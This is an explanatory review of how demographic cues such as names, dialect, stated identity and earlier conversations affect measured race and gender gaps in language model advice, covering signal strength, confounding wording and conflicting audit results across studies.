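# How demographic signal strength and wording distort measured group differences in language model responses

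## What does a measured difference between groups consist of?

People ask language models whether a symptom needs a doctor, what salary to request, or whether a landlord has broken the law. For many such questions the right answer does not depend on the asker's race or gender, and researchers test whether the models' answers depend on them anyway. The standard test adds a hint about the user to a request, swaps that hint for another, and compares the replies. The resulting difference reflects both the model's treatment of a group and the effect of whatever else the hint changed in the text. It also shrinks when the model does not detect the hint.

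Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran this test on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one of their requests, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor, requesting only a yes or a no. One version adds a note, like those chatbots keep about returning users, that the user's name is Tyrone. A second adds a note that the user is a Black male. A third rewrites the request from Standard American English (SAE) into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so that it begins "I done had unexplained weight loss". The last places the request after an earlier conversation in which a Black man asked about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power.

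Each of these hints is a *cue*, and the group that the researcher intends it to signal is the *cued group*. The model may not pick up the signal, so the researcher asks it in a separate prompt to guess who wrote the text. Its guess is the *inferred group*. The model's reply to the same request without a cue is the *no-cue baseline*. The *group gap* is the difference in average outcome between two cued groups. If the model answers yes to 80 of 100 requests with the name Tyrone and to 77 of the same 100 with the name Greg, the group gap is three percentage points.

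### From employers to models

The design comes from experiments on employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

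Randomly assigning names did not show what employers inferred from them, however. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that, strictly, they had measured effects of "the racial soundingness of names". Some employers may never have noticed the name, and the result may not hold for Black applicants whose names are not distinctive. They drew candidate names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race it suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed that check because many respondents did not think of them as Black names, although they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

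Models are easier to test than employers. An employer who has read a résumé under one name cannot judge it fresh under another, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages over many employers and many similar résumés. A researcher can give a model the same request under a hundred names, each time in a new session, and repeat every version to average out the randomness in the replies. The researcher can also measure a no-cue baseline, whereas an employer rarely sees a résumé without a name, and can run the recognition test on the model itself instead of on passers-by. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reports such a test using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns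 and similar markers. They then asked eight models, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to name the applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time.

This convenience also causes problems. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts, and with samples that large a trivial difference can pass a significance test, so the size and source of a gap matter more than its p-value. Cues have also become longer. Changing a name alters a word or two of a résumé, while putting a request into dialect rewrites all of it, and an earlier conversation can be many times longer than the question that follows it.

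### Three quantities behind one number

People who report a group gap may have any of three things in mind.

One component is the effect of the inferred group, which is how the reply would change if the model took the user to be Black instead of White while every word stayed the same. This effect is the closest to the ordinary idea of discrimination. Nobody can set the inferred group directly, because the model has only the words to infer it from. The nearest substitute is to add a note that states the user's race, but this makes the prompt less realistic.

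The experiment directly measures the effect of a particular cue, such as the change in the replies when the researcher changes the name from Greg to Tyrone. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback gap is an effect of this kind. Concluding that the effect also holds for another cue, or for the group as a whole, requires further argument.

Another measure is the total difference in the results that real members of two groups get, including differences that arise from their questions, phrasing and circumstances. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to provide a figure of this kind, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

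The effect of a cue and the total difference can go in opposite directions, as they did in Gaebler and colleagues' data. GPT-3.5 gave real White applicants a passing rating, defined as 4 or 5 out of 5, more often than real Black and Hispanic applicants. When the researchers changed only the names and other markers, it scored the minority versions moderately higher than the White versions. The figures for the real pool are imprecise, but both results could be correct, because real applicants also differ in experience and in how they answer interview questions, which the experiment holds fixed. Gaebler and colleagues also imagine a model that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone. Swapping names would not change its ratings, but it could still rate two groups of real applicants very differently.

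### Confounder or mediator

A *wording feature* is any measurable property of the text other than the group it signals, such as its length, formality, sentiment or topic. A wording feature that differs between the compared prompts and also affects the replies can be a *confounder* or a *mediator*. It is a confounder if its effect is mistaken for the effect of the group. It is a mediator if group membership affects the replies through it, as when members of one group raise a topic more often and the topic changes the advice.

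Whether conversation topic is a confounder or a mediator depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) sorted the opening prompts of real chatbot conversations by topic and found that Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants, and that older people discussed elections and travel more than younger ones. Suppose a researcher places these conversations before a salary question and finds that a model recommends different sums to Black and White users. If the researcher wants the effect of the group the model infers, climate talk is a confounder, because the model may have responded to the topic without inferring the user's race. The researcher should then hold topic constant. But climate talk is a mediator if the aim is to measure the total difference, and holding topic constant would remove part of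 what users experience, since Black and White users do have different conversations.

The data cannot show whether topic is a confounder or a mediator. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, describe topics as acting to some extent as stand-ins for groups, which fits both readings equally well. A researcher therefore has to specify which difference they want to measure before choosing what to control for.

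### An additive model of the gap

A simple equation shows how the pieces combine. Call the two sets of prompts *arms*, one cued as Black and one cued as White, and let both arms contain the same base requests. For each prompt $i$, write the reply as

$$y_i = \alpha_{b(i)} + \beta z_i + \sum_k \gamma_k x_{ik} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the reply, either a dollar figure or 1 for yes and 0 for no. The term $\alpha_{b(i)}$ is the usual level of reply for that base request, since some symptoms call for a doctor whoever has them. The indicator $z_i$ equals 1 when the model infers that the user is Black, and $\beta$ is the effect of that inference. Each $x_{ik}$ is a wording feature, $\gamma_k$ is the effect of one unit of it, and $e_i$ is everything else. Average each arm and subtract. The $\alpha$ terms vanish because the arms share their base requests, which leaves

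$$G = \beta S + \sum_k \gamma_k D_k + R$$

$G$ is the group gap. $S$ is the *signal contrast*, the rate at which the model infers Black from Black-cued prompts minus the rate at which it does so from White-cued prompts. $D_k$ is the average difference between the arms in wording feature $k$, and $R$ is the remainder. The gap is the effect of the inferred group times the signal contrast, plus each wording feature's effect times its difference between the arms, plus the remainder.

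Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model recommends $1,000 less when it infers that the user is Black. It makes that inference in 12 percent of the Black-cued prompts and 2 percent of the White-cued ones, so the signal contrast is 0.10 and this part of the gap is −$100. Suppose also that the Black-cued texts score half a grade lower on a readability scale, and that each grade adds $300 to the recommendation. This part of the gap is −$150. If there is no remainder, the researcher reports a gap of −$250. More than half of that gap comes from wording rather than race inference, yet the effect of the inferred group is four times as large as the reported gap. A weak cue can hide a large effect while wording adds a spurious one, and a researcher can't detect either from $G$ alone.

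A wording feature enters the gap only through the difference $D_k$. If earlier conversations make the prompts in both arms 300 words longer, the extra length may move every answer far from the no-cue baseline, but its effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one arm from the other. Neplenbroek and colleagues saw something like this in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. After PRISM conversations, the salaries these models recommended differed between gender groups by amounts on the order of $100, less than they differed from the baseline. Evidence that a feature affects replies therefore doesn't show that it distorts a group gap unless the feature also differs between the arms. In the usual dialect test, the White arm is the plain SAE request, so everything that the AAVE rewriting changes differs between the arms and none of it cancels.

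The equation assumes that effects add up, so a Black-sounding name must matter as much in a formal request as in a casual one. Any departure from this is counted in $R$. The equation also assumes that effects are linear, so every extra grade or word counts the same. It treats inference as all or nothing, although a model might lean slightly towards a group it would never name. The measured $z_i$ is a proxy, because it comes from the model's guess in a separate prompt. Tonneau and colleagues warn that such guesses are not direct evidence of what the model represents internally when it gives advice.

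Two more assumptions cause the most difficulty in practice. The first is that inference and wording are separate inputs, although the model infers the group from the wording. Casual spelling may alter the advice both directly and by changing the model's guess about the user, and the equation counts these two effects in separate terms. The second is that unmeasured properties are unrelated to the inferred group. If a name suggests social class as well as race, the class effect is included in $R$, which causes no problem until someone estimates the coefficients. When a researcher fits $\beta$ and the $\gamma_k$ by regression, as Tonneau and colleagues did for their three models, any omitted property that correlates with the inferred group will inflate or shrink $\beta$.

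### Do different cues measure the same thing?

Psychologists faced a version of this problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. They asked for evidence of *convergent validity*, meaning that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and *discriminant validity*, meaning that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. In particular, measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.

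Much published work failed that comparison. In an older study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings reflected the rating procedure far more than courtesy.

The idea applies to language models with the cued group in place of the trait and the cue in place of the method. For each pairing of cue and group, Tonneau and colleagues subtract the no-cue baseline from the reply to each request, then correlate the resulting lists of shifts. If cues are interchangeable, the shifts for a Black-sounding name should resemble the shifts for AAVE, and should resemble them more closely than the shifts for a White-sounding name do.

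The analogy is imperfect because courtesy and honesty are supposed to differ, whereas a model that rightly ignores race should respond to Black-sounding and White-sounding names in the same way. Its lists of shifts for the two groups would then correlate almost perfectly. A failure of discriminant validity can therefore be a sign that the model treats the groups equally, but it still undermines the claim that those shifts are the model's response to Black users. Wording shared by both arms also affects the correlations, because it pushes both lists of shifts in the same direction, even though it cancels out of the group gap.

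### The shared questions and conversations

Several of the main studies share materials, so quirks in those materials recur across them. The questions come from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), which reported that answers varied with users' identities in every domain tested. The set has 102 medical questions, 100 legal questions, 100 on eligibility for US government benefits, 132 on politically charged facts and 100 on starting salaries. Each question asks for a yes, a no or a single number. A doctor checked that the medical answers should not depend on the patient's demographics, and the salary questions state the job, employer, city, education and experience.

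For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues kept the wordings about which each model was least certain. For instance, a medical question combines a symptom with a duration and a request for advice, and they picked the duration and request that left the model's answer most evenly split. This makes small influences easier to detect, but two models may get slightly different questions, and gaps on this set are probably larger than on questions where a model has a firm answer.

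The conversations come from two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected Community Alignment from 3,603 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). In both datasets, participants described their own demographics, talked with one or more models and chose the replies they preferred. The studies of group gaps use only the English part of Community Alignment.

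| | PRISM | Community Alignment, English part |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 1,220, in India and the United States |
| Conversations | 8,011 | 26,521 |
| Choice of topic | Free in 3,113; the participant's values in 2,460; something controversial in 2,438 | One of 560 preset openers in 19,981; the participant's own opener in the rest |
| Models that replied | 21 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
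| Length | 3.4 turns on average | 2 to 4 turns |

PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and Kearney and colleagues note that the vast majority of its Black participants come from Africa. A Black–White gap computed on the full dataset therefore partly reflects differences between continents. Tonneau and colleagues avoid this by keeping only participants based in the United States. Kearney and colleagues end every conversation with the same question in the same words, so their gaps reflect differences in what people had talked about earlier but not in how they would have phrased the question, and they acknowledge this limit.

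Community Alignment has preset openers, so Tonneau and colleagues grouped its conversations into sets of four that began with the same opener, one each from a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. PRISM has no shared openers, so they matched its conversations on the number of turns and let the topics vary. They drew 50 sets from each collection and reused them for every question, so the 888,000 healthcare prompts per collection came from only 50 conversations per group. Adding more questions does not even out differences between those conversations. If several of the 50 from one group happen to be about job hunting, that topic confounds the total difference as well as the effect of the inferred group.

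## How much does the measured gap change when the cue changes?

Many audits use a single cue, usually a name, and report the result as the model's treatment of a group. That is reasonable only if another cue for the same group would give a similar result. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by pairing the same requests with four kinds of cue and comparing both the replies and the gaps between groups.

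### The same requests under four kinds of cue

The study expanded 501 healthcare, salary and legal questions from Kearney and colleagues' set by recombining their parts. Pairing 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking about medical care gave 4,440 healthcare requests. Combining job profiles with different cities gave 5,000 salary requests, and doing the same with legal scenarios gave 5,000 legal requests.

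Each request appeared with 200 first names from each of three published lists, 50 for every combination of race and gender. It also appeared after the 200 conversations drawn from each dataset, with 23 phrasings of a stated identity, and once in AAVE. GPT-5 nano wrote the AAVE versions and a native speaker checked them. All these versions and the uncued requests make up the 14.8 million prompts. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B answered each prompt three times, and GPT-5.2 answered once with its reasoning mode off.

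The average reply varied substantially with the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues reran GPT-5.2 on 150 prompts per task and condition, the share of yes answers to healthcare questions ranged from 72 to 92 percent across the eight conditions, and the average salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. Some of that spread may come from differences in the prompts sampled for each condition. Repeating a condition changed its average much less, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points for healthcare and $676 for salary.

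The table gives the correlations between the cues' shifts from the no-cue baseline, averaged over the three models. These correlations show whether two cues affect the same requests, which the averages for each cue do not.

| Lists of shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two different name lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from the two datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
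| Same race, earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Black users, AAVE and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue, overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

Replacing one list of names with another made little difference, even though the lists share few names. The replies changed much more with the type of cue than with the user's race. Replies to Black and White users differed most when the cue was a stated identity, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two groups, compared with 0.99 when the cue was a name or a conversation.

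Some of this agreement arises because every list of shifts subtracts the same baseline, which for each request consists of three replies from each open model and one from GPT-5.2. If the uncued request got a no by chance, every cue will seem to have pushed that answer towards yes, and the lists will correlate even if the cues have nothing in common. This affects the name lists most, because averaging over 100 Black names removes most other noise. Each request has only one AAVE version, so chance variation in its replies lowers AAVE's correlations. Tonneau and colleagues found the same pattern with rank correlations and cosine similarity, but neither measure removes noise in the baseline. Noise probably doesn't fully explain AAVE's low correlations, since AAVE is the only cue that rewrites the request itself.

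### Gaps that change direction

Tonneau and colleagues measured the racial gap by dividing the average reply to Black-cued prompts by the average reply to White-cued ones, so that 1 means parity. They did the same for women and men. They counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. Eight of the nine combinations of task and model contained a reversal for race, and eight contained one for gender.

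| Task and model | Black/White ratio, lowest to highest cue | Cues that disagree | Female/male ratio, lowest to highest cue | Cues that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, GPT-5.2 | 0.993–1.077 | 5 of 8 | 0.985–1.001 | 1 of 7 |
| Healthcare, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983–1.025 | 1 of 8 | 0.977–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Healthcare, OLMo2 7B | 1.001–1.075 (no reversal) | 0 of 8 | 0.994–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal, GPT-5.2 | 0.959–1.024 | 3 of 7 | 0.989–1.019 | 1 of 6 |
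| Legal, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950–1.000 | 1 of 8 | 0.990–1.032 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal, OLMo2 7B | 0.984–1.063 | 5 of 8 | 1.003–1.046 (no reversal) | 0 of 7 |
| Salary, GPT-5.2 | 0.999–1.018 | 3 of 8 | 0.999–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994–1.015 | 1 of 8 | 0.976–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary, OLMo2 7B | 0.920–1.006 | 4 of 8 | 0.976–1.004 | 2 of 7 |

Most of the reversals are slight. Only three of the eight race reversals and two of the eight gender reversals have both extremes at least one percent away from parity. In Llama's legal advice, the highest race ratio rounds to 1.000, but the result still counts as a reversal because the samples are large. Differences in the size of the gap matter more. On healthcare, an auditor using one cue would report that GPT-5.2 tells Black users to seek care almost 8 percent more often than White users, while one using another cue would find almost no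 difference. Names and earlier conversations mostly gave ratios near parity, but AAVE and stated identity often did not.

The "Cues that disagree" columns come from a second calculation. Tonneau and colleagues classified each cue's result as favouring one group, favouring the other, or treating them equally. They then counted the cues whose result differed from the most common one for the same task and model. For race, 23 of 71 cues differed (32.4 percent), and for gender, 14 of 62 did (22.6 percent). GPT-5.2 accounts for 11 of the 23 race disagreements and Llama for only three, so the problem is not confined to weak models.

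Tonneau and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. They count a cue as disagreeing if it shows parity where most cues show a gap favouring White users, even though it doesn't show a gap in the opposite direction. Their reference is also only the majority result across cues, since nobody knows the correct gap for these models, and it depends on which cues they included. Three of the seven or eight cues are name lists that give almost identical results, so they tend to fall on the same side of the majority. Name cues rarely departed from the reference, and never for gender, whereas AAVE did so in six of the nine race comparisons and conversations in five. An audit with three dialect cues and one name list might well have had a different majority. Replacing the majority with a precision-weighted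 average gave the same rates, but the name lists also weigh heavily in that average because they supply more than half of all the prompts. For race in GPT-5.2's healthcare advice and OLMo2's legal advice, five of eight cues disagreed with the reference, so the "majority" was three cues.

### How high correlations and conflicting verdicts coexist

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found much higher correlations between cues but still reached conflicting conclusions. The study gave each user a single attribute (a gender, a race or an age group) and signalled it in six ways. Four of the cues put a name or a stated identity in either the user's message or the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. The other two put the request after an earlier conversation, either a real one from PRISM or one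 in which a language model had played the user. The study put 1,666 questions to seven models: GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 (14B and 72B), Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). The questions included Kearney and colleagues' set, medical claims to judge true or false, moral disputes from Reddit, and requests for help writing about political issues.

Results under any two cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Weeber and colleagues then tested whether replies differed between groups for each of three attributes on each of eight tasks. Of these 24 comparisons, 1 was significant when names appeared in the system prompt, 20 when the user's message stated the user's identity, and 9 when the cue was a real conversation. Another cue produced the same set of significant differences in only two of those nine. The direction of the difference could also change with the cue. In the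 Reddit disputes and the political writing, conversations often produced higher scores for Black users than for White users, while stated identity did the reverse.

The correlations are high because they compare the replies themselves, not shifts from a baseline, and most of the variation in replies comes from the questions. A software engineer will get a higher salary figure than a cashier under any cue. Suppose that recommended salaries vary between questions with a standard deviation of $50,000, and that each cue also disturbs the answer to each question, at random, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The answers under two such cues correlate at

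$$\frac{50{,}000^2}{50{,}000^2 + 10{,}000^2} \approx 0.96$$

although the disturbances have nothing in common and are far larger than most group gaps. Subtracting the baseline, as Tonneau and colleagues did, takes out the variation between questions, which is probably the main reason their correlations between kinds of cue are lower. Weeber and colleagues' own results by task fit this account. Their correlations were above 0.98 for salaries, where job and city drive the answer, and between 0.73 and 0.90 for the medical claims.

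A correlation is also unaffected by any constant difference. If one cue lowers every recommendation to Black users by $1,000 and another raises every one by $1,000, the two lists of recommendations correlate perfectly while the gaps have opposite signs. Similarly, the 0.98 correlation between Black and White users in Tonneau and colleagues' data means that the two groups' replies shift on the same requests, but a uniform gap between the groups would show up only in the averages.

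Counts of significant results can also exaggerate differences between cues, because a cue with gaps just below the significance threshold would have a much lower count than one with gaps just above it. Weeber and colleagues' test did not match replies to the same question, so differences between questions added noise and made small gaps harder to detect.

### Stated identity against names

Even so, the contrast between 1 and 20 suggests that models react more to a stated identity than to a name. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found something similar when they asked models to speak as a member of a group instead of advising one. They indicated the group with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain description ("a Hispanic woman") or a labelled category ("a person of gender 'female'"). They combined each of these with three ways of assigning the role: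 a direct instruction, a third-person description, and an interview transcript for the model to continue.

Lutz and colleagues had five open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 32B and 7B, and Gemma 3 27B) write self-descriptions for personas from 15 groups. They counted the words that appeared significantly more often for each group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black women. For Llama 3.3 70B, they used a regression to estimate how much this count varied across groups. The standard deviation was about 14 words with plain descriptions and direct instructions, and about 8 when names replaced the descriptions. Replacing the direct instructions with an interview format reduced it by nearly as much, and both changes reduced it in all five models. But some names may not have signaled the intended group. The models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans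 to be French, and one wrote about a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. The smaller differences with names may therefore reflect less stereotyping or less recognition of the groups.

More recent models behave in much the same way. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on a set of moral dilemmas, and reports that replacing demographic labels with first names lowered net bias in most of them. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly models link words from a multi-ethnic variety of Dutch with stereotypical names. When the language varieties and ethnic groups were not explicitly named, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. Naming them raised scores across models.

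The direction of the effect is a separate question. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models play a physician who rates a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decides whether to give opioids. The cue describes the patient, not the user. In November 2026 they tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, several with reasoning both on and off. They compared the responses for each identity with those for a White man in the same case, using six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset.

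None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Correcting within each model and cue instead left six significant differences, all from prompts that stated the patient's identity. In all six, the Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioids than the White man. The largest difference in pain rating was 0.17 points. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training makes models respond more carefully when a prompt mentions a protected attribute.

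The estimates for stated identity and names are closer together than those six results suggest, where only stated identity appears to have an effect. With reasoning off, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.147 points above White men's when the prompt stated race, and 0.140 points above when it gave only a name. Only the first difference passed the narrower correction. Of the 17 model configurations that answered the clinician's cases, 15 gave Black patients higher average ratings than White patients when identity was stated, and 12 did when the prompt used names. The median differences across all 17 were 0.03 points with stated identity and 0.02 with names.

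Young and Matthews also found a possible false positive in their own data. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly above that of White men, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names. The other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Young and Matthews did not test this contrast formally, but it suggests why Tonneau and colleagues' name lists agree so well. Averaging over 50 names per group evens out differences between individual names, which an audit with one or two names per group can't do.

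### Changing the question instead of the cue

A researcher can also keep the cue fixed and change how the model delivers its judgement. Martin Lukk's 2026 benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this also holds in hiring, lending and medical triage, with names as the only cue. The study covered two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, and three proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. All five are weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, but much closer to them than Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo2 7B are.

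The reversal between rating and ranking did not appear. In hiring, the Black–White gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two methods, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, and none of the 36 planned contrasts between groups was significant after correction. Black job applicants did score 0.047 points higher on the five-point rating scale, about half the advantage Lukk reported. Extra ranking data for hiring ruled out a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported, but the data for lending and triage were too imprecise to do so.

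List order had the largest effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. Applicants listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic contrast. The interval for the difference between these figures includes zero, so the order effect was comparable to the largest demographic effect but not reliably larger. Young and Matthews cite this paper as showing that the choice between rating and ranking rivalled the demographic effects, but the experiment did not find this. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that order mattered more than the gender, age, popularity or race associated with the names. Models choosing between two names were 2.5 to 22 times more likely to pick the first than the second. Researchers can stop order from distorting a group gap by listing each group first equally often, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

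One of their checks also shows how easily a change in wording can seem to reverse a gap. When they reworded the rating instruction, Black applicants now appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01 points.

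Entire bias tests can disagree, just as cues can. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests detected gender bias about occupations. Models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, but leaned towards male stereotypes when they wrote freely or decided whom a pronoun referred to. The tests' rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W = 0.07, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is full agreement). The ranking included only nine models, so the analysis could have missed weak agreement, but agreement did not improve after adding six weaker models that differed more from one another.

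OpenAI lists only one bias evaluation for GPT-5.6, a test of "first-person fairness" that uses the user's name as its cue. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that information other than names probably affects the results. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, responses usually showed parity between groups when the cue was a name, so a test based on names alone would have missed most of the gaps that appeared with dialect and stated identity.

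## How clearly does each cue reveal race or gender to a model?

If a model does not infer a user's race or gender from a cue, it cannot treat the user as a member of the group the cue is meant to signal. *Signal strength* is how often a cue leads the model to infer that group. Among commonly used cues, it ranges from almost never to nearly always. Researchers estimate it by asking the model to guess the race or gender of the prompt's writer, or by testing whether the model's internal activations contain that information.

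### Asking the model to guess

Tonneau and colleagues gave each cued request back to the model and asked it to classify the writer's race as Black, White or Unknown. The instructions said that the writer lived in the United States and that most of the texts contained demographic cues. The model could answer Unknown only for a text with "no meaningful demographic signal whatsoever". If unsure, it had to choose whichever race was more plausible given language patterns in the US population.

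These rules push doubtful cases towards White, because most Americans are White. Suppose a name raises the model's estimate that the user is Black from 5 to 40 percent. The model still answers White and the test records no signal, although that increase could affect the model's advice. The test can also overstate the signal. A model that has just read that cues are present may infer a race from a question about weight loss, when it would never have considered race while answering the question. The rates also depend on the "Unknown" option, even if the cue stays the same. Making that option easier to choose would lower the rates for both races, and removing it would force the model to guess without evidence.

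Varying the question is an easy check. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which uses models to classify academic authors by name, tried four versions each of its race and gender questions on 200 names before settling on one. Some versions changed the categories and others added labelled examples.

Tonneau and colleagues used one wording throughout. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which each model guessed Black, averaged over healthcare, salary and legal requests. The three name lists come from Rosenman and colleagues, Elder and Hayes, and Tzioumis.

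| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| AAVE | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Names, Rosenman list | 11.2 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Names, Elder and Hayes list | 4.7 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Names, Tzioumis list | 4.7 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Earlier conversation, PRISM | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0.0 |
| Earlier conversation, Community Alignment | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.0 |

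Only an explicit statement of identity reliably reveals race or gender to a model. How clearly names reveal it varies a good deal by list, probably because some lists have more distinctive names. The Rosenman list has Jamarcus and Laquanda, whereas Elder and Hayes include Marcus and Wanda, and Tzioumis includes Horace and Minnie. GPT-5.2 recognised names from the Rosenman list about four times as often as those from Elder and Hayes, so two audits that both use "Black-sounding names" may differ greatly in signal strength.

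In the stated-identity row, OLMo2 named the right race in only 65.1 percent of prompts, even though each prompt stated it outright. Its zeros elsewhere may therefore come from trouble with the task or an extreme reluctance to answer "Black", as well as from weak cues.

Models know more about names than these low rates suggest. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, to classify the race of voters from Florida and North Carolina who had reported their own. Accuracy reached 84.7 percent on samples balanced by group. But that task was about the name, and the records included surnames, while the models in Tonneau and colleagues' study saw a first name in a note above a request about something else. Whether models use what they know about names depends on the prompt.

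### Why recall alone misleads

The rates in the table are *recall*: of the prompts cued as Black, the share that the model called Black. A model that guessed Black for everybody would have perfect recall without detecting anything. *Precision* is the share of the model's Black guesses that were correct. With both figures, and equal numbers of Black-cued and White-cued prompts, one can work out how often the model guessed Black for White-cued prompts:

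$$\text{false rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

The signal contrast, which is what matters for a group gap, is recall minus the false rate. Tonneau and colleagues report precision only for Llama 3.1 8B. The recall figures below pool all the prompts, so some differ slightly from the averages above. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Cue, Llama 3.1 8B | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | False rate (%) | Signal contrast (points) |
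|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| Names, Rosenman list | 11.5 | 86.7 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| Names, Elder and Hayes list | 4.9 | 73.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Names, Tzioumis list | 4.8 | 72.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Conversation, PRISM | 1.7 | 79.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Conversation, Community Alignment | 0.13 | 61.9 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Precision alone is no better a guide than recall alone. Precision for Community Alignment conversations is 61.9 percent, but Llama hardly ever made the guess being scored. The published precision for AAVE is 100 percent by construction, because every prompt in the dialect condition counts as Black-cued and no Black guess can be wrong. The contrast for AAVE is at most its pooled recall of 14.8 points, and it is lower if Llama sometimes guesses Black from the same requests in SAE.

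Llama also defaults strongly to White. With names from Elder and Hayes, it guessed White for 98 percent of the White names and about 94 percent of the Black ones. Its accuracy on the White names alone would therefore overstate how well it recognises White users.

Without a precision figure for GPT-5.2, its 35.6 percent recall on the Rosenman names cannot be converted into a contrast. If GPT-5.2, like Llama, rarely guesses Black for White names, the contrast would be over 30 points, and the names would be a usable cue for GPT-5.2, though a poor one for Llama.

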